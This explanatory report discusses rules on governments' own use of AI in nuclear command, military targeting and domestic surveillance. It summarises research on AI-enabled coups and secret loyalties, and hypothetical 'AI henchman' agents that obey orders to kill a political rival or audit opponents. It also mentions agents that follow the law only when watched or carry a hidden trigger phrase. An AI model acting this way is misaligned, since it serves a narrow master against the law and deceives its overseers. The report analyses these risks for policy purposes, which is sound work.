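# AI safety rules for governments' own use of AI in nuclear command, targeting and domestic surveillance

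## How states use AI in these three fields, and what a rule on state use is

Governments, like companies, use artificial intelligence (AI) largely because it can sort more material than people can, and faster. Some uses, though, belong almost entirely to the state. A rule on state use limits a government's own use of AI or sets conditions on it, whoever wrote the rule. The more familiar kind of AI regulation covers private deployment, meaning the release or use of AI by companies and individuals outside government. The question of rules on state use is most pressing in nuclear command, the choice of targets in war, and domestic surveillance, in which a government collects or analyses information about people inside its own country.

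### Missile warning, target selection and face matching

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders a launch. The American version comprises, by some estimates, more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and much of it dates from the Cold War. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how the system responds to a missile launch. A satellite detects the rocket's heat, and computers compare the signal with preset thresholds. The system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a ground radar, have detected the threat. The alert goes to a command centre, where officers check it against further sources while software calculates the trajectory,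 the likely point of impact and the time left. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

AI could enter at several of these steps. Saltini and colleagues expect it to be used mainly to merge sensor data, which might reduce false alarms, and to draw up options for commanders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising the system and that humans would still make the final decisions. It is hard to tell how far this work has gone because much of NC3 is classified, and Saltini and colleagues had to infer a good deal from open documents. *Left of Launch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes less visible uses in logistics, maintenance and modelling, which senior decision-makers may not recognise as relevant to nuclear weapons.

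Targeting software is further along. The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the system helped American forces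 strike more than 1,000 targets.

These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the boxes are right. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment urged the Pentagon to collect that information, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Other armed forces have comparable software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

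In domestic surveillance, agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a face or takes fingerprints, and the app looks for a match in government records. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used them while detaining both suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. Software can also attach names to purchased records. For example, an agency that buys phone-location data from a broker can look for the phone that spends every night at a certain address, and then look up who lives there.

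### Who decides: in, on and out of the loop

The AI in each of these examples is decision support, meaning that it sorts information, gives warnings or suggests options while a person still makes the decision. A system acts autonomously when it takes the decisive step itself. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, a definition close to the one in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*. The ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) notes that some air-defence systems count as autonomous weapons although they run on simple fixed rules rather than AI, and that an AI system that only advises a human decision-maker does not count as one.

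People in the field describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, as with Maven's strike order. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can stop it, as when an operator supervises an air-defence battery firing at incoming missiles. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody takes part in the decision or can intervene.

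Sources disagree on which of these positions count as autonomous, which matters to anyone drafting a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates lethal autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised, on-the-loop weapons. The directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, so a ban on "autonomous weapons" would cover many more systems under the directive's definition than under the primer's. The in-the-loop category is also broader than it sounds. Under the directive, it includes weapons whose software finds, tracks and prioritises the targets and times the shot, provided that an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of them. Choosing a general class, such as one model of tank, is not enough.

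The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems. By November, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cited one from a United Nations expert group. That definition largely follows the American wording but covers only lethal systems, meaning those whose attacks cause loss of life. Even an agreed definition has to set a cutoff on what *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes as a spectrum of autonomy, on which a system may steer itself but not choose its targets, or choose its targets but not fire.

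Software makes the line even harder to maintain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the programs that merge sensor data, assign targets and direct drones can "select and engage" targets, and that the Pentagon should treat them as weapon systems in their own right. The argument is strong, because a software update could remove the approval step from a targeting system without any change to the drones or missiles.

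An approval step also doesn't guarantee that a person has really decided. Suppose an ICE agent stops someone in the street, scans the person's face with an app and gets back a name and an immigration status. Formally, the agent decides whether to make an arrest. But a coalition of campaign groups, in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), says that ICE treats the match as a definitive finding of immigration status, although the latest known departmental policy forbids enforcement based solely on facial recognition. The coalition opposes the app, so its account of ICE's practice deserves some caution. Even so, an agent with little time and perhaps no second source to hand is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

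Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this point about military AI at the September hearing. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the members, as Military Times reported. A person who gives final approval may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

### Base rates and false alarms

How much to trust an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing being sought is before any alarm sounds. People tend to overlook the base rate.

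A library has a gate that beeps when someone carries out a book without borrowing it. Of 10,000 visitors in a month, 10 do so, and the gate catches 9 of them. It also beeps by mistake at 1% of the other visitors, or about 100 people, so 9 of about 109 beeps are genuine, or one in twelve. If 1,000 of the 10,000 visitors took books without borrowing them, the same gate with the same error rates would catch 900 of them and beep wrongly at 90 others, so ten in eleven beeps would be genuine.

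In general, let *p* be the base rate, *h* the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of harmless cases that set it off as well. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is even smaller. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that a system is "99% accurate".

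Police who scan a crowd for a few wanted people face the same problem as the first library. Nuclear warning is the extreme case, because no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has so far been false. This is why the American requirement for two sensors makes sense. If the honest library added a second gate with the same error rates and counted only visitors who set off both, mistaken alarms would fall from about 100 to about 1, and the gates would still catch 8 of the 10 books. This gain depends on the two gates making their mistakes independently. If the same belt buckle sets off both, the second gate adds nothing. Similarly, two sensor feeds that pass through one AI model are no longer fully independent checks, because a single fault in the model can distort both.

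### Four kinds of rule

Rules on state use come in four basic kinds, which drafters often combine. The sentences in this table are invented, to show the form.

| Kind of rule | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ban on a use | "No agency may use an AI system to issue or transmit an order to launch a nuclear weapon." |
| Testing or approval before use | "No unit may use target-recognition software until an office outside the programme has tested it in the conditions in which the unit will fight." |
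| Required human decision | "An officer may not arrest a person on the strength of a face match until the officer has confirmed that person's identity from a separate source." |
| Disclosure or record-keeping | "Each agency shall publish, every January, a list of the AI systems it uses on people inside the country, with the supplier and purpose of each." |

The Pentagon's guidance on software development, which took effect in September 2026, contains all four. It covers programmers who write code with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it bars them from entering non-public information into AI services that the department has not approved. AI-written code must go through review and security testing before it is added to a codebase. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must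 keep a record of the models and versions they used.

The four kinds of rule fail in different ways. A ban depends on how well it defines what it forbids, which is why the word "autonomous" causes trouble. Tests mislead when they use an even mix of real and harmless cases and report the percentage the system got right, since the system will meet a very different mix in service. A required human decision can become a tap on a screen with little thought behind it. Disclosure doesn't itself prevent any use of AI, but without it outsiders can hardly tell whether an agency has kept the other rules.

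### Whom a rule can bind, and what outsiders can see

A rule also has to specify which bodies it covers. These could include the armed forces, the intelligence services, the police, civilian agencies such as immigration or tax offices, and the contractors who supply them. A rule that strictly limits one of these bodies may not limit another. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, applies throughout the Department of Defense, but a review by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch found that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency and that no government-wide policy covers such weapons in policing or border control.

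Agencies also share tools with each other. In November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the federal border agency provided a face-recognition app for state and local police. A rule that covered only federal agencies would not apply to those police. Governments usually set rules for contractors in their contracts. The Pentagon's software guidance, for instance, requires contracts to guarantee that AI suppliers will not train outside models on government data and will let officials audit the use of their services. Suppliers can also set their own limits, as the AI company Anthropic did before the Pentagon broke with it in 2026.

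Most of the evidence on these uses is American, largely because American institutions make the government release documents. A White House budget memorandum requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) used one of these inventories to report what the Department of Homeland Security used AI for most in 2025. Congress holds hearings and has ordered an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Even Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning was released in 2026, with redactions, under freedom-of-information law, and *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines it.

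The public record of US military AI use still has large gaps. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that facts about military AI have often come from reporters and whistleblowers. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, by UN and Iranian counts. Within two weeks, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped pick the target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the hearing six months later.

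Beijing and Moscow face no comparable pressure from an independent legislature, courts or press. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) can quote little from either government on nuclear weapons and AI beyond brief statements of principle. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of weapons systems, and a Russian report of 2026 promises human judgement a "decisive role". Outsiders rely on researchers and battlefield evidence to learn which systems the two armed forces actually use. CSIS describes Russia's Glaz/Groza software and its V2U drone, both in use in the war against Ukraine. American failures are therefore much easier to document than Chinese or Russian ones, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to which government takes more care.

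## Deciding whether the state should be bound at all

A rule on the state's use of AI takes time and money to follow, and it limits officials who often have the power to block it. Before drafting one, a lawmaker needs to decide whether the state should be bound at all, since it already answers to voters, courts and a constitution. Americans disagreed about this in 2026. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and replacing the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged Congress to write limits on military AI into the 2027 defence bill.

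### The case for binding the state

A company that misuses AI can lose customers, lawsuits or its licence, but a government agency mostly doesn't face these pressures. People can't switch to a rival immigration service, legal immunities shield the state and its staff from many lawsuits, and security agencies largely regulate themselves. If these pressures are what makes companies careful, the state needs a rule to replace them.

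The legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer by themselves, must obey the law wherever the government uses them to exercise coercive powers such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They take no strong position on whether the law should stop private users from running agents that would break the law, because police and civil suits can deal with much of the harm. A law that binds companies but exempts the security services is roughly the reverse of their position.

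*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect their eyesight. The warden, angry about an insult to a guard, forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay. But that law makes only a "person" liable, so if an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, the prisoner could not sue the software. The medical staff would have a defence because the note deceived them, and a state with strong immunity would be protected too.

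Agencies do face pressures of their own, however. Legislators control their budgets, judges can order them to stop, and voters can remove the politicians who oversee them. A legislature could also close the gap in the prison example without any rule on AI, by making whoever put the software in charge liable for what it does. That would help a prisoner who finds out about the forged note, but it would do little for someone who never learns that a face match put them on a watch list, because they wouldn't know they had a reason to sue.

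Lawsuits, inquiries and elections after the event can compensate some victims and discourage a repeat, but they can't undo a nuclear launch or a strike on a school. Safeguards against irreversible mistakes therefore have to work beforehand. This reasoning applies to accidents as well as to lawbreaking, where O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use it to argue that officials should refuse an illegal order rather than obey it and accept the penalty later.

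A failure to act can also be irreversible. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing about a planned space-based interceptor. The Cipher Brief reported that it is meant to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. Requiring human approval could use up much of that time. Irreversibility therefore doesn't always favour caution. A drafter has to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from acting too late, and the answer may be different for a missile interceptor than for a nuclear launch.

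The most distinctive argument for binding the state is about obedience. It runs as follows:

1. To break the law on a large scale, or to seize power, a leader has always needed many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate.
2. Some of them refuse, out of conscience or fear of prosecution, and leaders who expect refusals may not give the order.
3. AI agents that developers build simply to obey will not refuse.
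4. A government that replaces its staff with such agents therefore loses a check on its power, unless a rule requires the agents to refuse unlawful orders.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, a coup, and describes three dangers. A head of state could have military AI systems made loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system before the armed forces adopt it. A small group could also have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan and carry out a coup. Company insiders could bring about the last two without holding public office, so a rule on state use would cover only part of the risk.

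O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal to its boss and has no built-in respect for the law an "AI henchman". Their example adapts a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse. In the paper's version, set in 2032, the president instead gives the order to a team of AI agents that specialise in cyber operations. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add a less dramatic case, in which AI agents at the tax authority pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

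Their remedy is "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. Congress would fund a government agency's AI agents only if the agency first showed, by a specified test, that they met this standard. The agents would have legal duties but no rights. The standard is the law rather than a set of moral principles, partly because law comes from a short list of recognised sources and has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* point out.

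One difficulty is technical, because developers do not know how to guarantee that an AI system will follow any set of instructions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note that an agent might obey the law only while someone is watching, or that a hidden phrase might switch off its restraint. Another difficulty is constitutional. An agent that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, perhaps in the middle of a battle, and somebody has to decide whose reading of the law it follows. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether Congress can require agents to refuse unlawful orders without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think it can, but they want a stronger argument.

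This worry already applies, though, because even software that only gives advice reduces the number of people who might object. The Army's Maven targeting cell has about a hundredth as many members as the 2003 cell whose performance it matched, which leaves far fewer people who could notice something wrong and say no.

That drop in staffing is also an argument for revisiting existing laws. If it takes ten officers to follow one person round the clock, a force of 10,000 could follow 1,000 people only by dropping all its other work. Legislators could leave much surveillance unregulated because the number of officers it required kept it rare. Software that tracks phones or faces removes that constraint, while the law still permits what it did before. If lawmakers want surveillance to stay rare, they now have to limit it deliberately.

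Justice Samuel Alito made this point in 2012 in *United States v. Jones*, a case about a GPS tracker that police had fixed to a car, and suggested that legislation might be the best remedy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that laws for humans may fail when an act is harmless if a person does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Its example is the manipulation of financial markets, but the same could be true of targeting. The law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately, and until recently the hours it took to plan an attack limited how many there could be.

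A fair objection is that more surveillance or more strikes may do no wrong if each one is lawful. Cost was a crude limit that shielded kidnappers as well as protesters. Courts can also adapt old law to new tools, as the US Supreme Court did in 2018 when it ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, and judges can only rule on the cases that people bring. The argument for binding the state is therefore strong for domestic surveillance, where the amount of surveillance alone can frighten people out of lawful protest. It is less clear for targeting, where more lawful strikes might either shorten a war or widen it.

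The last argument for binding the state is that a government that exempts itself has a weaker case when it asks companies and foreign armies to accept limits on AI, because people are less willing to accept limits from someone who refuses them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, comes close to this view in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of short essays. Nguyen wants Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into law because this "turns a posture into a clear, credible commitment".

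The argument that a state should bind itself to set an example has only modest historical support. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to all its other members, yet nearly every country has joined. The other members did want something in return, and the five had to promise to negotiate disarmament. But states evidently accept unequal rules when those rules serve their own security. A government that bound itself only to set an example could easily find that no others followed.

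### Objections to any rule

NSPM-11 opens with the benefits the White House expects from AI: protection for troops, precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, and a lasting technical lead over other countries. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. Three of the objections that follow from this position would, if sound, count against almost any rule on state use of AI.

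Officials most often argue against binding the state by pointing to competition. They say that military strength increasingly depends on AI and that rivals use it without restraint, so a prudent government wouldn't adopt a rule that slows only its own side. The White House says that competitors deploy AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Michael told the senators that China copies American models cheaply by "distilling" them (training a new model on an existing model's answers) and then removes their safeguards. He put the American lead at six to twelve months.

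The premise about rivals is hard to check, because outsiders know little about Chinese and Russian practice. Even if it is true, the conclusion holds only for rules that reduce military advantage. A ban on using face recognition against protesters in Chicago does not help China. If a rival automates part of its nuclear command, that does not make it safer for the United States to do the same, because each side would then also be exposed to the other's false alarms. Some rules also make forces stronger, because commanders need equipment that works. The White House accepts this in the memorandum, which requires rigorous testing of the AI that agencies adopt.

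O'Keefe and colleagues take foreign competition seriously but draw a different conclusion from it. They doubt a simple ban on government use of AI agents because citizens would lose better public services, officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise untrustworthy AI in private hands, and a government that held back might later feel forced to catch up with foreign competitors. They think it is more useful to ask which laws should constrain the agents than whether to have agents at all. Competition is a much weaker argument against such laws than against a ban.

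A second objection is that the state is already bound. The constitution, statutes and the law of armed conflict apply to officials whatever tools they use. A special rule for AI would therefore either repeat existing law or forbid something the public has chosen, through its laws, to allow. NSPM-11 reflects this view in requiring every use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. The Pentagon took the same position in its dispute with Anthropic, when it demanded the right to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes".

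EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses such assurances as lip service. A stronger objection is that general laws mostly forbid bad outcomes and leave open how to avoid them. Aircraft still need certification even though negligent killing is illegal. The law of armed conflict likewise demands precautions before an attack, but it sets no maximum error rate for target-recognition software and doesn't specify the conditions for testing it. Many offences also depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes is hard to apply to an AI system. If software mistakes a school for a barracks and an officer approves the strike in good faith, perhaps nobody has committed a crime.

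The objection does hold against a rule that merely repeats the law. One such rule, in NSPM-11, forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which leaves them free to do anything they could lawfully do before. Nguyen finds that the memorandum does not settle whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress gets to draw the line between lawful and unlawful, and would give that role to Congress.

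The third objection is about who should decide. Voters choose a president, the president directs the commanders, and each commander answers to a superior for the result. An outside rule shifts part of the decision to lawyers, suppliers or auditors who will not have to answer for a lost battle. It may also forbid the right action in a situation its drafters did not foresee. On this view, officials should be free to act and take the blame when they act badly. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the same chain of accountability, from voters to the president they elected to the soldier.

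Michael Horowitz, who helped run the Pentagon's policy on emerging technology under President Biden, agrees with a good part of this. He writes that the right way to govern military AI is to keep humans responsible and accountable, and that experts of both parties have said so for years. He finds more continuity than change between the Biden and Trump memoranda. But such a system, he writes, "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances", and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. He wants Congress to keep a close watch on how the security agencies use AI.

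Voters can't punish a mistake they never hear about, and the Pentagon has been slow to explain the strike on the school in Minab. A statute also doesn't take power away from elected leaders, since members of Congress are elected too and civilian control of the armed forces has always included the rules they write. The objection holds only as a warning against writing too much detail into law. A legislature can sensibly require a person to approve each strike, but it would be foolish to set how many seconds that person should spend on it.

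### Objections to a badly drawn rule

Two further complaints common in Washington are reasons to write a better rule, though people often present them as reasons to have none.

AI changes within months and a statute can take years to amend, so a rule written today will soon forbid something harmless or miss something dangerous. At the May hearing, Michael said that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries can now do and what American forces had learned in the war with Iran. He expected such policies to change more often in future. NSPM-11 accordingly orders a new version of the directive and a review every year.

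Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the hearing, started from the same facts but worried about too little control. The Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and tests drones and other uncrewed systems in large numbers, from $225 million to about $55 billion in one year. It was also combining autonomous munitions with AI-driven targeting at a pace that, in Ernst's words, the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She asked if there had been a formal review of whether the rules were keeping up. An outdated directive can therefore justify either looser or tighter rules. In both cases, drafters have reason to set a date for review and to avoid naming particular technologies, since a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch will not go out of date when a new AI model is released.

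The other complaint is that if AI protects soldiers and spares civilians, every month that agencies spend on approvals leads to avoidable deaths. This is the strongest point in the White House's case, and critics of military AI tend to pass over it. Assessing it requires an estimate of the benefits of the delay.

Suppose that a new targeting aid saves *b* lives a month if it works and costs *c* lives a month if it has a hidden fault. Let *q* be the probability that it works. A test takes *T* months and always finds the fault. Without the test, the fault would go unnoticed in service for *L* months. On average, waiting for the test costs *qbT* lives and saves (1 − *q*)*cL*, so the test is worth the wait if

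(1 − *q*)*cL* > *qbT*.

In an invented example, a test takes three months and *b* and *c* both equal 10. If officials are already 90% sure that the system works, the test is worthwhile only if a fault would otherwise stay hidden for more than 27 months. If they are 60% sure, the threshold falls to four and a half months. The complaint therefore has force when a well-understood system faces a long approval process, because the delay probably does lead to deaths. But a short test of an unfamiliar system probably saves lives, especially in war, where it can take months to learn what went wrong in a single strike. An agency can also shorten the wait by trying the system first in a few units or on low-risk tasks.

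### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about these uses several times in the spring of 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were publicly fighting over the company's refusal to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Three of the polls were published with their full wording: ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026). Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words.

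| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 2,200 US adults, 6–8 March | Agree or disagree: decisions on lethal force in war "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| ARI | Same | Should the government be allowed to use AI "to continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens"? | 24% yes, 62% no |
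| ARI | Same | Support or oppose "limits on the U.S. government's use of artificial intelligence surveillance tools" to protect privacy and constitutional rights | 57% support, about a quarter oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, 19–23 March | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | Same | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes?" | 45% support, 44% oppose |
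| YouGov | 1,120 US adult citizens, 20–22 April | Agree or disagree with a statement that includes "Our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" | 60% agree, 12% disagree |

The wording of the questions strongly affects the answers. Only 24% accept AI surveillance when the question describes continuous tracking of citizens, but 45% accept it when the question mentions the military and "security purposes". YouGov took its statement from a post by Palantir, the company that builds Maven, and the statement refers to theatrical debates, which few people will say they favour. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group with its own position. Its vice president of policy signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, according to ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*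 (2026). Quinnipiac's question on targets is the most neutral of the six but also the vaguest, since someone answering it might picture software that draws boxes on a screen or a drone that kills without human approval.

Support for a human final decision is consistent across question wordings and parties. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% of 1,976 adults surveyed for the technology-policy think tank on 25 February said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The parties disagree about what AI may do before that decision. Quinnipiac University found that Republicans support AI target selection by 56% to 27%, while Democrats oppose it by 72% to 20%.

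Public opinion also depends on what people think rival countries are doing. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup survey in which 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Many people, it seems, would accept limits as long as other countries did.

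Polls can show legislators whether voters would support a rule, and voters clearly support requiring a human decision on lethal force. Polls can also show what people regard as acceptable, which matters in a democracy even when experts disagree. They can't show that a rule would save lives, and they can't settle the law. ITIF found that 70% of adults think AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but that is for judges to decide. Many of these opinions are also lightly held. In the same survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Support for a company's limits is also different from support for public rules. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic against the defence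 secretary, which reveals little about the statute they would want. All six surveys sampled the general public or voters. Officers, analysts and police, who would have to work under the rules, might see drawbacks that other people miss.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters and opponents of binding the state often share the goals of winning wars, sparing civilians and keeping the government within the law. Much of their disagreement is about a few questions of fact.

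Armed forces could find out fairly easily how much a particular rule slows them down by running the same exercise with and without an approval step and recording the time taken and the mistakes caught. Few commanders would object to a step that takes ten seconds and catches one wrong target in fifty, but the critics of bureaucracy would be right about one that takes ten minutes and catches nothing. The result for missile defence will not carry over to immigration arrests, where an officer can nearly always wait.

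Another question is whether AI protects troops and civilians. The White House says it can when agencies adopt it appropriately. Testing that claim requires comparing the rates of mistaken strikes with and without the software under similar conditions, and the Pentagon has not published those rates.

It is hard to learn how much the state loses when software replaces people who might refuse orders. A leader who expects a refusal may never give the order, which leaves little trace. Historians can study coups that failed when soldiers stayed in their barracks, but they can't count the coups that were never attempted because leaders expected soldiers to refuse. Researchers can test whether developers can build agents that reliably refuse unlawful orders. The tests would have to include cases where the agents have no sign that anyone is watching.

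The case for binding the state also depends on how well existing checks work. A new rule adds little if courts, inspectors and legislators usually find misuse within weeks. But if the public usually learns of misuse through leaks years later, or never learns of it, officials are answerable mostly in theory. A review of known cases could establish who found each one and how long it took, although it would miss every case that stayed secret.

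Finally, the competition argument needs evidence about what rivals gain from having fewer limits. Intelligence agencies probably know more about this than they publish. An official who relies on the argument should be able to show a legislature, in closed session if necessary, a specific capability that a rival has and the proposed rule would forbid.

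## How rules on the state differ from rules on private companies

A legislature can't regulate the state simply by copying its rules for companies, because those rules rely on fines, licences and lawsuits, which have much less effect on a government. The table compares the US rules at the end of 2026 for a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, with those for an agency that does military or intelligence work.

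| | Frontier developer | Security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | State legislatures, plus federal officials acting through orders and export controls | Mostly the president and the agency's own department, within the limits of statutes and the Constitution |
| Who approves a system | On paper, nobody; in practice, federal officials have held back some models since June 2026 | Officials in the same department |
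| What it must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Very little, since the public inventories of government AI leave out military and intelligence systems |
| Who can sue | State authorities, and injured people under ordinary law | People who can prove that the agency harmed them personally, if Congress has allowed the suit and the evidence isn't secret |
| Penalty | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Usually a court order to stop, sometimes compensation |
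| Who pays | The company's owners | Taxpayers |

### What frontier developers face

The written rules for AI developers come from US states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time also requires independent audits.

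The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including sending the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. This duty is the closest these laws come to a rule on state use, since most of a security agency's AI use is internal.

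Congress has not yet passed its own law. The first version of the House's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would still apply.

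Federal officials have acted without such a law. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework. The government runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing requirement.

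Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing. He repeated the argument in October in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). His think tank often criticizes the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

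The licensing label fits the effect, since OpenAI waited for officials to agree before its full release. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but had not published it by October. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and most decisions under the export-control statute are exempt from ordinary judicial review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them. The same compromise could work for rules on the state's own secret systems.

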